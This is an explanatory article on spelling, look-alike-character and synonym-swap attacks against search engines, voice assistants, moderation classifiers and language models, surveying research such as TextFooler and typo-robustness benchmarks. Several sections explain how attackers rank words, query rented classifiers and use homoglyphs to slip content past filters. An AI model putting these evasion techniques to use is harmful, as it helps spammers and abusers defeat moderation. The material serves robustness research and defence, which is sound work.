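# Spelling and Word-Replacement Attacks on Search Engines, Voice Assistants and Other Language Services

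## What the services do with words, and how words are altered

A spelling or word-replacement attack is a small change to a text that leaves its meaning clear to a human reader but changes what a computer service does with it. The change, which researchers call a perturbation, might be a swapped letter, a character that looks like another, or a synonym. The most relevant services here are search engines, voice assistants, machine translators, and the classifiers that websites rent to sort comments and reviews.

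### One input through each service

Google's technical guide to Search describes three stages, the first two of which happen before a user enters a query. First, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download text and images. Other software then analyses each page, groups it with near-duplicates and stores the results in the search index, a table that links terms to the pages containing them. In the last stage, called serving, the engine finds pages in the index that match the user's query and ranks them.

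Google corrects the spelling of a query before it searches. A 2021 Google post on spelling gives the example "average home coast". A simple dictionary check would accept "coast" because it is an English word, but Google's model uses the whole query, and the other words make "cost" far more likely. Bing also corrects spelling first. Microsoft's *Speller100*, a post about Bing's multilingual spelling system, describes correction as the very first component of the search stack, because a wrong spelling retrieves the wrong documents and the error affects every later step.

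After correcting the query, the engine expands it with synonyms. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* gives the example of someone who types "change laptop brightness" when the manufacturer wrote "adjust laptop brightness". The engine then looks for matching pages, and the most basic sign of relevance is still that a page contains the words of the query. It then ranks the pages using factors such as links from prominent websites and the searcher's location.

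Search engines now often add a written answer. According to Google's guide for website owners, Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from the index, and a language model writes a response from them. The model may also generate related queries, which Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to a search for the best herbicides. Altered words can therefore reach the answer through either what the user typed or the retrieved pages.

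Estimates of how often searchers see such an answer vary widely. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. An AI Overview, Google's summary on the results page, appeared for 13.7% of them and for nearly 65% of those phrased as questions, according to their university, WashU (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews* relays a much higher figure for autumn 2026 from companies that sell search-tracking tools, though one of those companies reported just over 62%, and another's 82.5% covers only US searches for brand names. The choice of queries probably explains much of the gap, and growth over the summer may explain some. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search, made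 up 6.8% of searches in October 2026 data from the measurement firm Similarweb. Many searchers now get more than the page of links that a researcher testing Google in 2020 would have seen.

A voice assistant first converts speech into text. When someone says "open Rain Sounds", speech-recognition software chooses words based on how well they fit the sound and how likely they are to occur in that order. Another component identifies the intended action (here, launching something) and the name. The assistant then looks for that name among its skills, which are third-party applications that users open by speaking their names, and starts the best match. The user gets no list of results to choose from and finds out which skill has opened by listening to it. Newer assistants use a large language model for much of the work between recognizing the speech and opening the skill, but they still have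 to match the spoken name to one application.

A text classifier involves fewer steps. The customer's program sends a comment over the internet, the service cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words), and a model returns a label or a score, such as 0.92 for toxicity. The customer sets a threshold, and if the score is above it, the website deletes the comment, holds it back or sends it to a moderator. Perspective, from Google's unit Jigsaw, is a well-known service that scores comments for toxicity. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) lists it as the target of two published attacks in a table of character-level work.

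Machine translators also split text into tokens, but they have to produce a whole text. Current systems generate the translation one token at a time, and each choice depends on the source sentence and the words already produced. A misspelled noun may be copied unchanged, translated as the wrong word, or cause errors elsewhere in the sentence. Users usually cannot read one of the two languages, so a fluent mistranslation is much harder for them to spot than irrelevant search results.

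### Changes inside words and changes of words

A character-level change adds, drops, swaps or replaces letters within a word, or inserts an invisible character. For example, "recipe" becomes "recpie", or the Latin "a" in "pan" is replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same on screen but has a different computer code. Such look-alike characters are called homoglyphs. A word-level change replaces the whole word, as when "cheap flights" becomes "inexpensive flights".

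Alsmadi and colleagues make the same distinction, and add changes to whole sentences and combinations of all these types. They also count antonyms among the possible word replacements, which conflicts with the idea that a change should preserve meaning. "Expensive flights" is a different request from "cheap flights", so a service that treats it differently has not made an error. Checking that the meaning is unchanged matters more for word-level results than for character-level ones, because a reader can nearly always recognize "recpie" as "recipe", while a supposed synonym may have changed the meaning.

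Some changes belong to both levels, because replacing a letter can produce another real word. *Bing Search Quality Insights*, Kleban's 2013 account of Bing's spelling system, gives the query "how can you sea if money is reel", in which "sea" is both one letter away from "see" and a sound-alike. Microsoft's engineers call this a real-word error, as against a non-word error such as "recpie", and it can be detected only from the surrounding words. Kleban put the average Bing query at around three words, which provide little context. *Google Shares First AI Mode Usage Data After One Year* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) reports that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. The extra words should make correction easier, though the article has no data on spelling.

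### Accidents, respellings and attacks

Typing errors are accidental misspellings, and they are common in search queries. Google said at its Search On event in October 2020 that one query in ten is misspelled (9to5Google, 2020), and repeated the figure in its 2021 post. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing* (2021) reported in February that Microsoft's figure for Bing was about 15%.

Both figures come from the companies' own announcements of new spelling systems, and both are more than five years old. Neither company explains what it counted as a misspelling, or whether a query typed by a million people counts once or a million times. The gap between 10% and 15% therefore doesn't show that Bing's users spell worse than Google's. The figures do suggest that misspelled queries are a routine part of search traffic, at roughly one in ten.

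Misspelled queries also vary widely. Google separates slips of the finger ("ytoube") from what it calls conceptual mistakes, where people guess at a spelling they don't know ("gobblydegook"). It counts over 10,000 variations of queries like "YouTube" from slips alone, and by Kleban's count, Bing had received more than 2,000 versions of "Schwarzenegger". Many misspelled queries appear only once, so no list of known errors can cover them all. Microsoft calculates that, with 15% of queries misspelled, a system that corrects half of them leaves errors in 7.5% of all queries. When the company tried its new system on live Bing traffic, the number of empty result pages fell by up to 30%.

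Many deliberate misspellings are not hostile. People write "sooo good" for emphasis and "gr8" to save effort. They also write "unalive" for "kill" because they expect a platform's filter to penalise the plain word. This is the same technique an attacker uses, even if the writer is only describing a bereavement. An attack here means a change chosen to make a service fail its operator or its users. The service receives the same characters in either case, with no record of why the writer chose them.

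The edits themselves do not reveal an attacker either. Microsoft trained its corrector on ordinary web text that its engineers had damaged by rotation, insertion, deletion and replacement. DeepWordBug, an attack program that Alsmadi and colleagues describe, uses nearly the same four operations. But it first alters the words of a text to rank them by how much each one affects the classifier's output, then applies its edits to the highest-ranked words. A careless typist hits those words only by chance, so a system can cope well with typing errors and still do badly against someone who chooses where to put them.

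### What attackers want, and what they have to work with

Someone who wants to hide content, such as a spammer or abusive commenter, writes the entire text and can rewrite it freely. On a social platform, the attacker may learn only whether the post stays up. But if the platform rents its classifier from a company that sells to anyone, the attacker can open an account with that company and get an exact score for every draft before posting.

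The owner of a web page who wants it to appear in search results has less control. The owner chooses the words on the page, but the searcher chooses the query and the engine sets the ranking formula. The owner can run searches, see where the page ranks, and adjust the page. An obvious tactic is to publish a page for every way people might phrase a search. Google says that doing this mainly to manipulate rankings or its written answers breaks its spam policy, and that its systems can find a relevant page without an exact match of words. Its guide does not cover whether that holds for rare or invented words.

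An attack that diverts a user depends on the user taking part unknowingly. The publisher of a voice skill chooses its name and controls what happens once it opens, but someone else has to speak. The publisher can test names beforehand by playing recordings to an assistant at home and noting which ones it confuses. The equivalent on a search engine is a page that targets one particular misspelling.

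Other attackers simply want a service to work badly. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) lists degraded output among the goals of attacks on language models. Attackers who garble their own requests spoil only their own results, so they have to put the altered text where another person's system will pick it up. The survey counts retrieved information, such as websites and documents, as an entry point alongside the user's own prompt.

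Degrading a service usually takes only an untargeted attack, where any wrong output is enough. The other aims generally need a targeted attack, because the spam has to be labelled "not spam" and the request has to open one specific skill. Targeted attacks are generally harder, but against a filter with only two labels the two kinds of attack are the same, since each input has only one wrong label.

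Nearly all these people are outsiders. They can mount a black-box attack, in which the attacker sends inputs and sees outputs but cannot see inside the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can calculate which change will move the output most. An outsider has to search for that change with repeated queries, which cost money and may draw attention, or build a stand-in model from the target's outputs, attack it, and hope the same changes work on the target. A successful white-box attack in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that an outsider could do the same, unless the researchers also tried the altered texts on the real service.

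### Models, live services and actual abuse

Researchers who test a model on their own computers can change one letter, keep everything else the same and measure the effect. They mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs, usually those the system first handled correctly, on which the attack changes the result. These tests give good evidence about the model, but a laboratory model typically has no spelling corrector in front of it and no moderator behind it. A test on a live service includes whatever the company has put around the model, but it describes the service on one date, because the company can change the system without telling anyone. Neither kind of test can show that anyone uses these attacks for gain. That requires counting planted pages, confusable skills or respelled posts, and such counts miss whatever the investigators fail to recognise.

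Live tests have a further weakness, because researchers usually send their queries by script, and a script may not get the results a person would. *Google Plays Dumb*, an October 2026 report from Nozzle, which sells software for tracking search rankings, describes Google giving such trackers results about a single word of the query. For "easy strawberry jam", the links were about the television series *Easy*. The pattern had come and gone since March, and from mid-September it affected up to two fifths of result pages a day. Search Engine Journal's *Rank Trackers Find Google Results About One Word Of A Query* reported that a second vendor, SE Ranking, found something similar in its own sample. The share of keywords with at least one unrelated listing rose from 0.09% on 16 September to 67.2% on 24 September, and those listings were almost always at position nine or lower. Both companies have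 a product to sell, and their methods differ too much to compare the rates directly. Anyone using a script that week to test whether a misspelled word derails a Google search would have got unrelated results for correctly spelled queries too, and without those queries as a control would have blamed the spelling.

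## Why a small change in spelling can change the result

### The problem stated formally

Write x for a text that the service handles correctly, x′ for the altered version and F for the service, so that F(x) is the label, ranking or transcript that comes back. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put two conditions on x′:

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here S is a function that scores how similar two texts are, and ε is the lowest score that still counts as "the same text". Anyone can check the first condition by sending both texts and comparing the results. The second is harder to check because nobody has a formula for sameness of meaning, so researchers use three substitutes.

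Edit distance counts the letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It suits character-level changes, where a short distance usually means a reader can still recognize the word. But it doesn't measure meaning. "The food is now good" is one letter away from "The food is not good", while "cheap" and "inexpensive" are many letters apart.

Sentence-vector similarity is meant to fill that gap. A program called an encoder turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and S is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested this measure on news items altered by TextFooler, the word-swapping program of Jin and colleagues, by putting different kinds of words into the same positions. Antonyms scored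 about as high as synonyms. Even with random common words in up to ten positions, similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and attack programs often set their minimum at 0.85 or lower. The encoder's score mostly reflects the fact that the two sentences still share most of their words.

People can judge the altered text instead, but their answers depend on the question they are asked. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether the altered sentence was similar to the original. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two texts similar just because they differ in only a few words, and asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning. They also argued that an attack might have to meet three other conditions: correct grammar, a limit on how many characters change, and no sign of tampering. Which of the four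 conditions matter depends on the attacker. For example, someone sharing a pirated PDF doesn't mind if readers notice altered words, because the readers want the file anyway.

### An unknown word loses its weight

Spelling changes work most simply against classifiers that store a fixed dictionary of words, each with a weight or vector learned from training data. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) points out that any such dictionary is small compared with the number of possible strings. There are 26ⁿ strings of n letters, or about 209 billion for eight letters. A misspelled eight-letter word is therefore almost always missing from the dictionary, and the classifier gives every missing string the same "unknown" entry, whatever the original word was.

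Suppose a toy sentiment classifier adds up one weight per word and labels a review positive if the sum is above zero. Training has given "clever" a weight of +1.5, "plot" +0.1, "dreadful" −2.3 and "acting" +0.2, and unknown words score zero.

| Review | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|
| clever plot, dreadful acting | 1.5 + 0.1 − 2.3 + 0.2 = −0.5 | negative |
| clever plot, draedful acting | 1.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = +1.8 | positive |
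| celver plot, dreadful acting | 0 + 0.1 − 2.3 + 0.2 = −2.0 | negative |
| clever polt, dreadful acting | 1.5 + 0 − 2.3 + 0.2 = −0.6 | negative |
| clever plot, dreadful atcing | 1.5 + 0.1 − 2.3 + 0 = −0.7 | negative |

Swapping two letters in "dreadful" removes the only negative weight and flips the label to positive. The same swap in any of the other three words leaves the review negative. The flip also depends on how close the original score was to zero. If the reviewer had added "boring", with a weight of −2.0, the misspelled version would score −0.2 and stay negative, so the attacker would have to misspell that word too.

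### Counting the misspellings

A site that knows about "draedful" can add it to its dictionary, or to its block list if the word is one it wants to refuse. The trouble is the number of others. Take a word of n letters in a 26-letter alphabet and allow one edit:

- deleting a letter: n ways
- swapping two neighbouring letters: n − 1 ways
- replacing a letter with a different one: 25n ways
- inserting a letter: 26(n + 1) ways

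The total is 53n + 25, or 449 for an eight-letter word such as "dreadful". Some of these are duplicates, since adding a "d" before the first "d" gives the same string as adding it after. Removing them leaves 441.

A block list of 500 such words would need over 220,000 extra entries to cover single edits. Two edits give roughly 100,000 variants of each word, many of them still readable. Attackers can also use characters other than the 26 letters. Including the ten digits, which allows "dr3adful", raises the total for an eight-letter word from 449 to 619 before duplicates are removed, and look-alike characters from other scripts raise it much further.

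A filter can avoid storing all this by measuring the edit distance from each incoming word to each blocked one. This catches every variant within a set limit, but also ordinary words that fall within it. "Kill" is one edit from "will", "bill", "fill", "hill" and "skill". Short words have the most neighbours like these, and many words that sites want to block are short.

### A misspelling breaks into unfamiliar tokens

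Current language models have no unknown words in this sense, because their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, can build any string from smaller pieces. A common word is usually one token, while a rare string takes several. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025), for example, "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". The model has learned a lot about both pieces, but nothing related to youth. Other misspellings produce pieces the model has learned very little about. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which splits into "ass" and the rare token "sembly".

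*SuTRA* (2026), which proposes a new tokenizer for Indian languages, compared the tokens of 10,000 words in each of Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati before and after small alterations. With byte-pair encoding, a standard method that builds tokens from frequent letter sequences, the overlap was 0.386, 0.305 and 0.319 respectively, where 1 means identical tokens. The alterations included changed suffixes as well as typing errors, so these figures don't measure the effect of misspelling alone. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to a one-character error than those that use smaller units, because the error can split a familiar word from one token into several.

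However, different tokens do not always lead to a different result. Rabe and Clymo (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, count 22 distinct tokens that GPT-4 uses for a handful of ways to write "strawberry", with and without capitals, spaces and surrounding symbols. Any language model has to learn that such sequences stand for the same word, and large models have mostly learned it. Tsuji and colleagues asked models for the word that matches a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of each definition. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, still got 86% right, and the largest, with 27 billion, got 95%. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, but it fell less for the larger models.

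To find the parts of the network that correct misspellings, the same researchers picked out the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to typing errors. They compared misspelled words with correctly spelled words split into the same number of tokens, so that unusual splitting alone could not explain the response. Switching these neurons off in the smallest model lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. It also lowered accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so the neurons evidently contribute to general language processing too. Correcting a typing error seems to be part of how the model assembles any word from its pieces and context.

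Training also affects how well a model handles unusual tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) kept the spelling unchanged but split the text into unusual tokens, down to single characters. Models trained only to predict text could not continue it coherently, but the same models could after being trained to follow instructions. This is a gentler test than a misspelling, which changes the letters as well as the tokens, but it suggests that unusual tokens alone do not defeat a modern chatbot. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews research that also found newer models more resilient. The performance of neural models from 2018 dropped sharply on noisy text, while GPT-4 came close to human resilience.

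### A synonym falls on the other side of the boundary

A word-level change avoids all of this, since the replacement is a correctly spelled word in the system's vocabulary. It works because two words that mean the same to a reader can have different learned weights. Suppose "atrocious" appeared in only a few of the toy classifier's training reviews and received a weight of −1.2. Then "clever plot, atrocious acting" scores +0.6 and is classified as positive, though the new wording is, if anything, harsher.

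The toy classifier's decision boundary is a score of zero. In a neural network, each text is a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions, and the boundary is a surface that separates points with one label from those with another. Training determines the surface's position well where there were many examples and loosely elsewhere, so two texts can lie close together but on opposite sides of it. Morris and colleagues found an example in a version of BERT, a Google language model, adapted to label film reviews positive or negative. It correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" made it label the review positive.

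Finding true synonyms automatically is hard. Attack programs often look for words with similar vectors, but a word's vector is based on the words that appear around it. "Worst" and "better" appear in similar sentences, and Li and colleagues found that in some sets of vectors one is the other's nearest neighbour. TextFooler uses vectors that their makers adjusted to move opposites further apart.

### Different codes and likely sounds

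A search index can fail on a change that nobody can see. Software compares strings by their character codes, so it treats a word with a look-alike character as a different term. Suppose an index lists pages 3, 8 and 12 under "pan", and page 40 spells the word with the Cyrillic "a". The index then has a second entry, identical on screen, which lists only page 40. Someone who types "pan" on an English keyboard gets pages 3, 8 and 12, while someone who pastes in the altered word gets page 40. An invisible character inside the word has the same effect.

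Engines can prevent some of this by converting characters to a standard form before they store or look up a term. The usual Unicode conversions turn the full-width "a" used in East Asian typesetting into the ordinary one. They don't change the Cyrillic letter, because it belongs to another alphabet, so merging the two requires a separate table of look-alikes. Even when an exact match fails, spelling correction and matching by meaning may still find the right results.

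A speech recogniser can substitute one word for another even when nobody has altered the input. The classic design picks the words W that maximize P(A | W) × P(W), where P(A | W) measures how well the audio A fits the words and P(W) measures how likely the words are. For example, a user might ask for a skill called "Rill Sounds" (a rill is a small stream). The audio fits "rill" at 0.6 and "real" at 0.3, but in the recogniser's training text "real" appears in that position once in 2,000 phrases and "rill" once in a million. The products are 0.0000006 for "rill" and 0.00015 for "real", so the recogniser scores the wrong word 250 times higher and picks it. Newer recognisers learn both factors in a single network and can spell out words they have never met, but they still favour common ones.

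### Why chosen errors work better than random ones

In the toy review, only one word in four could flip the label. In a 200-word review, the share is usually far smaller, because most words have little effect on the label and the rest of the text outweighs any one of them.

TextFooler, like DeepWordBug, ranks the words first. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and measures how far the confidence score falls. It then starts with the word that mattered most and tries up to 50 replacements with the nearest word vectors. It discards any that are a different part of speech or bring sentence similarity below the threshold. If a remaining replacement changes the label, the program stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. Against BERT on IMDB film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut accuracy from 90.9% to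 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review.

The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of word. If each random error had an independent 1% chance of changing the label, an attacker who could try 300 of them would find at least one that worked about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each score can do better.

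Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested random word replacement as a defence in *BERT is Robust!*, and their results also show how random changes compare with deliberate attacks. They made eight copies of each text, replaced 40% of the words other than common function words with random near neighbours, and added up BERT's scores for the eight. Accuracy on Yelp reviews fell only from 97.3% to 94.5%, although far more words had changed than in a typical attack. On news topics it fell from 94.6% to 87.9%. TextFooler had succeeded against the same models on 90% of the Yelp reviews and 85% of the news items. When the researchers applied random replacements to the attacked texts, its success rates dropped to 6% and 10%. Random changes rarely make a correct result wrong, but they often undo an attack because it depends on particular words.

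### Why an attack can carry over to another model

Altered text that works against a stand-in model sometimes works against the target too, because models resemble each other. Developers train them on overlapping data and often start from the same published network or tokenizer, so the models rely on the same informative words.

A second toy classifier, trained on other reviews, has weights of +1.2 for "clever", 0 for "plot", −2.0 for "dreadful" and +0.1 for "acting". It also classifies the original review as negative, with a score of −0.7. "Draedful" is missing from its dictionary too, so the misspelled review scores +1.3 and the attack still works. But if this classifier learned a weight of −1.9 for "atrocious", the review with that synonym scores −0.6 and the attack fails, because it depended on a quirk of the first model. A misspelling should transfer more readily than a synonym between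 classifiers with fixed dictionaries, but it should stop working once the target has a spelling corrector.

Li and colleagues report that texts they had altered to mislead their own models also changed the results of several commercial services. The experiment with definitions by Tsuji and colleagues involves a milder form of this transfer between models. They used the smallest Gemma model to choose which word to misspell, even when testing the larger ones. The larger models may therefore have been more accurate partly because the errors were not chosen to mislead them.

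### Whether swapped words keep their meaning

A high success rate for a word-level attack means little if the replacement words change the meaning of the text. Morris and colleagues tested this for TextFooler and an older program, GeneticAttack. On a scale where 4 meant that judges agreed the meaning was preserved, TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a classifier could reasonably label negative.

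They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until judges did agree, and added a grammar checker. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, and dropped by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets. The stricter version still found some attacks, such as changing "film" to "films", so the weakness is real, but attacks succeed much less often than first reported.

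Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by four programs fail to preserve meaning. They had crowdworkers rate individual swaps, and counted an attack as valid only if every swap in the text passed. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps passed when raters could see the surrounding words, so an attack with three swaps would have a 1.4% chance (0.24³) of being valid. This calculation treats swaps as independent, which they aren't. The standard is also severe, because one clumsy replacement disqualifies a long review whose message is otherwise clear.

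The fault lies partly in the source of the replacements. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, a program that takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and found that only about 20% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. Most of the others matched a different sense of the word, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". An automatic tool identified the sense of each word, and such tools make errors, but there were too many mismatches for those errors to explain them all.

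The attacks look more successful when readers judge the whole text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate the sentiment of altered IMDB reviews. They found that 93% of TextFooler's successful examples kept the original sentiment, though leaving out texts with an exactly neutral average rating may have inflated this figure. They also had 43 crowdworkers attempt the attack by hand. The workers changed the classifier's label in 49% of reviews, but only 58% of those successes kept the sentiment, so the task is hard for people too.

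The largest of these reader studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), had results between those of the others. It showed 378 people texts altered by nine word-swapping programs, and they gave 28% of these texts a different label from the original's. They also mislabelled 11% of unaltered texts, so the swaps account for perhaps 17 percentage points. Readers labelled 86% of TextFooler's texts correctly, close to the 89% for unaltered texts, but only 55% of those from two programs that let a language model propose the replacements. They suspected computer alteration in 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals.

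These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies addressed different questions. In one of the reviews that Mozes and colleagues used, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest" in a complaint about one of the dullest films the writer had ever seen. The replacement changes the word's meaning, so the attack is invalid by the standard of Morris or Hauser. Readers still gave the review the most negative rating available, because the rest of it was clearly negative. Such an attack may be good enough for a spammer or an abusive commenter, who needs only the overall message to get through. It would not work for a search query or an instruction, where the whole request can depend on a single word.

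The dispute largely does not apply to character-level changes. Li and colleagues report that readers correctly recognized 94.9% of their altered texts. But such changes are easy to see, so Dyrmishi and colleagues left them out of their study. They add that spelling and grammar checkers can reverse these changes.

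## Laboratory tests of typing errors in language models and search rankers

In most laboratory tests of typing errors, researchers take a set of questions with known answers, add random errors to a copy, and send both versions directly to a model on their own computers. The drop in accuracy shows how much careless typing affects a model used without a spelling corrector.

### Errors modelled on real keyboards

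*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in 12 languages. The models came from three families that anyone can download (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2) and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other half were versions of those models trained to follow instructions. All date from 2024 and 2025, and the main commercial chatbots now run on much larger models.

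The researchers generated errors with MulTypo, a program they wrote to imitate typing on each language's physical keyboard. It picks words at random, with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get an error as a four-letter one. It then replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two that a touch typist would type with different hands. It never alters numbers, because a changed number could change the right answer.

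The researchers also asked people whether the errors looked natural. On average, English speakers accepted as natural 10 of 15 sentences altered by MulTypo, but fewer than 5 of 15 with errors made without regard to keyboard layout. Arabic speakers' judgments of the two types did not differ significantly, so the Arabic results are a weaker guide to real typing.

The error rates were one, four and seven errors per ten words (10%, 40% and 70%). Real text usually has fewer. Google says one query in ten is misspelled, and Bing queries average about three words, which implies roughly one misspelled word in 30. The lowest rate in the test is about three times that, and the highest is far above almost anyone's rate of typing errors.

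At the 10% rate, the instruction-trained Qwen models fell from just over 50 to about 45 on a reading comprehension test. Their scores barely fell on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At the higher rates, scores on school mathematics problems fell most. Gemma's fell from about 48 to 33 at the 40% rate, and Qwen's from about 40 to 27 at 70%.

Part of this difference probably comes from how the tasks are scored. A model choosing one of three labels for a pair of sentences will be right a third of the time by guessing, so its score can't fall very far. Scores on mathematics problems can fall further, because guessing rarely works and one misread word, such as "each" or "remaining", can make every later step wrong.

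Gan and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that typing errors weaken language models' reasoning in English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) summarizes that finding as a substantial loss from only a few errors. Zhao and colleagues also tested models on 60 harder problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy again fell for nearly every model and language as typing errors increased.

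The gap between scores on clean and misspelled questions stayed almost the same whether the prompt contained zero, one, three or five worked examples. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text, but the trained models often lost at least as many points to errors as the base models did.

### Realistic errors do less damage than random ones

How errors are generated can matter as much as how many there are. Zhao and colleagues tested one model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, on mathematics problems with errors from three sources: MulTypo, mistakes that Wikipedia editors had corrected, and random edits made without regard to keyboard layout.

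| Errors per ten words | MulTypo | Wikipedia edits | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 42.7 | 36.2 | 26.0 |
| 7 | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

The researchers suggest that models cope better with realistic errors because their training data contained similar ones. That could explain why MulTypo's errors did less damage than random edits, but the real errors from Wikipedia did more damage than MulTypo's at the higher rates. Some of that difference may arise because the Wikipedia collection includes edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which may have limited its damage.

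A test that uses only random edits probably overstates how much ordinary typists' errors lower a model's score. At seven errors per ten words, such a test would have given this model a score of 12 instead of nearly 39.

### Losses by language

The same study compared eight languages at the 10% rate, averaging over all tasks available in each. The table gives the change relative to the clean score.

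| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% | −5.1% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages with plenty of training data and a Latin script. The Hindi results fit this well, since scores fell by between 8.6% and 10% in every model family. But Russian scores fell sharply in two families and less than English scores in the third, so neither the script nor the amount of Russian text online can fully explain the results. OLMo's Bengali score probably fell only slightly because it was already low, at 20.3, on clean text.

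Gemma's English score went up when the researchers added errors. Misspellings are unlikely to improve a model's performance, so differences of about 2% in this table may be due to chance.

Translation followed a similar pattern. Gemma models handled errors in the source text better when translating from English than into it. A typo in Bengali text therefore harms its English translation more than a typo in English text harms its Bengali translation. This is a problem for people who read only English, because they cannot notice errors in the Bengali source.

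MulTypo cannot simulate Chinese typing, where people usually enter sounds and pick characters from a list. It also models only physical keyboards, although many people type on phones, where they make different errors and autocorrect fixes some of them.

### One wrong key in Japanese

Japanese has a similar conversion step. Most people type the sounds in Latin letters, and a program called an input method editor, or IME, turns them into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka" produces the word for participation. If the typist enters "sanak" by mistake, the editor may produce two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k". Swapping two letters can therefore make the whole word unrecognizable, whereas an English reader would still recognize "particiaption".

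Mibayashi and Ohshima tested how typing errors affect 11 language models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. They took 128 questions from each of three Japanese multiple-choice tests, which covered academic knowledge, common sense and Japanese culture. They altered about 10% of the eligible words or characters in each question and left the answer choices unchanged. For keyboard errors, they converted the Japanese back into Latin letters, changed a letter, and converted the result into Japanese again.

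| Type of error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Wrong key | 54.2% |
| Keys in the wrong order | 56.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Full-width letters and digits | 61.0% |

Replacing a word with another that sounds the same did surprisingly little harm. In one question about Nintendo consoles, the researchers changed the Japanese word for "currently" to the word for "original sin", which is also pronounced "genzai", and the model still answered correctly because the rest of the question gave it enough information.

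But the last three rows probably understate the effect of those errors. The researchers could swap a same-sounding word only if the question contained one from their list, and the last two changes apply only to Latin letters and digits. Many everyday Japanese questions have neither, so the averages probably include questions that did not change. The 0.4-point gap for same-sounding words amounts to fewer than two of the 384 questions.

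Keyboard errors lowered accuracy most on the common-sense questions, where the average fell from 84.7% to 73.0% with wrong keys. A Japanese version of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model, further trained by reinforcement learning, dropped from 93.8% to 68.0%. This model writes out its reasoning before answering, and the researchers stopped it after 1,024 tokens, so some of its failures may be questions on which it reached the limit before giving an answer.

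### Whether larger models cope better

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, because their scores fall by a smaller percentage. At the 10% error rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo showed the same trend, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%.

These percentages depend heavily on the starting score. The smallest Gemma fell from about 23.8 to 21.5, and the largest from about 61.4 to 59.1. Both lost roughly 2.3 points, so they got about the same number of additional questions wrong, but that loss is a smaller percentage of the larger model's score.

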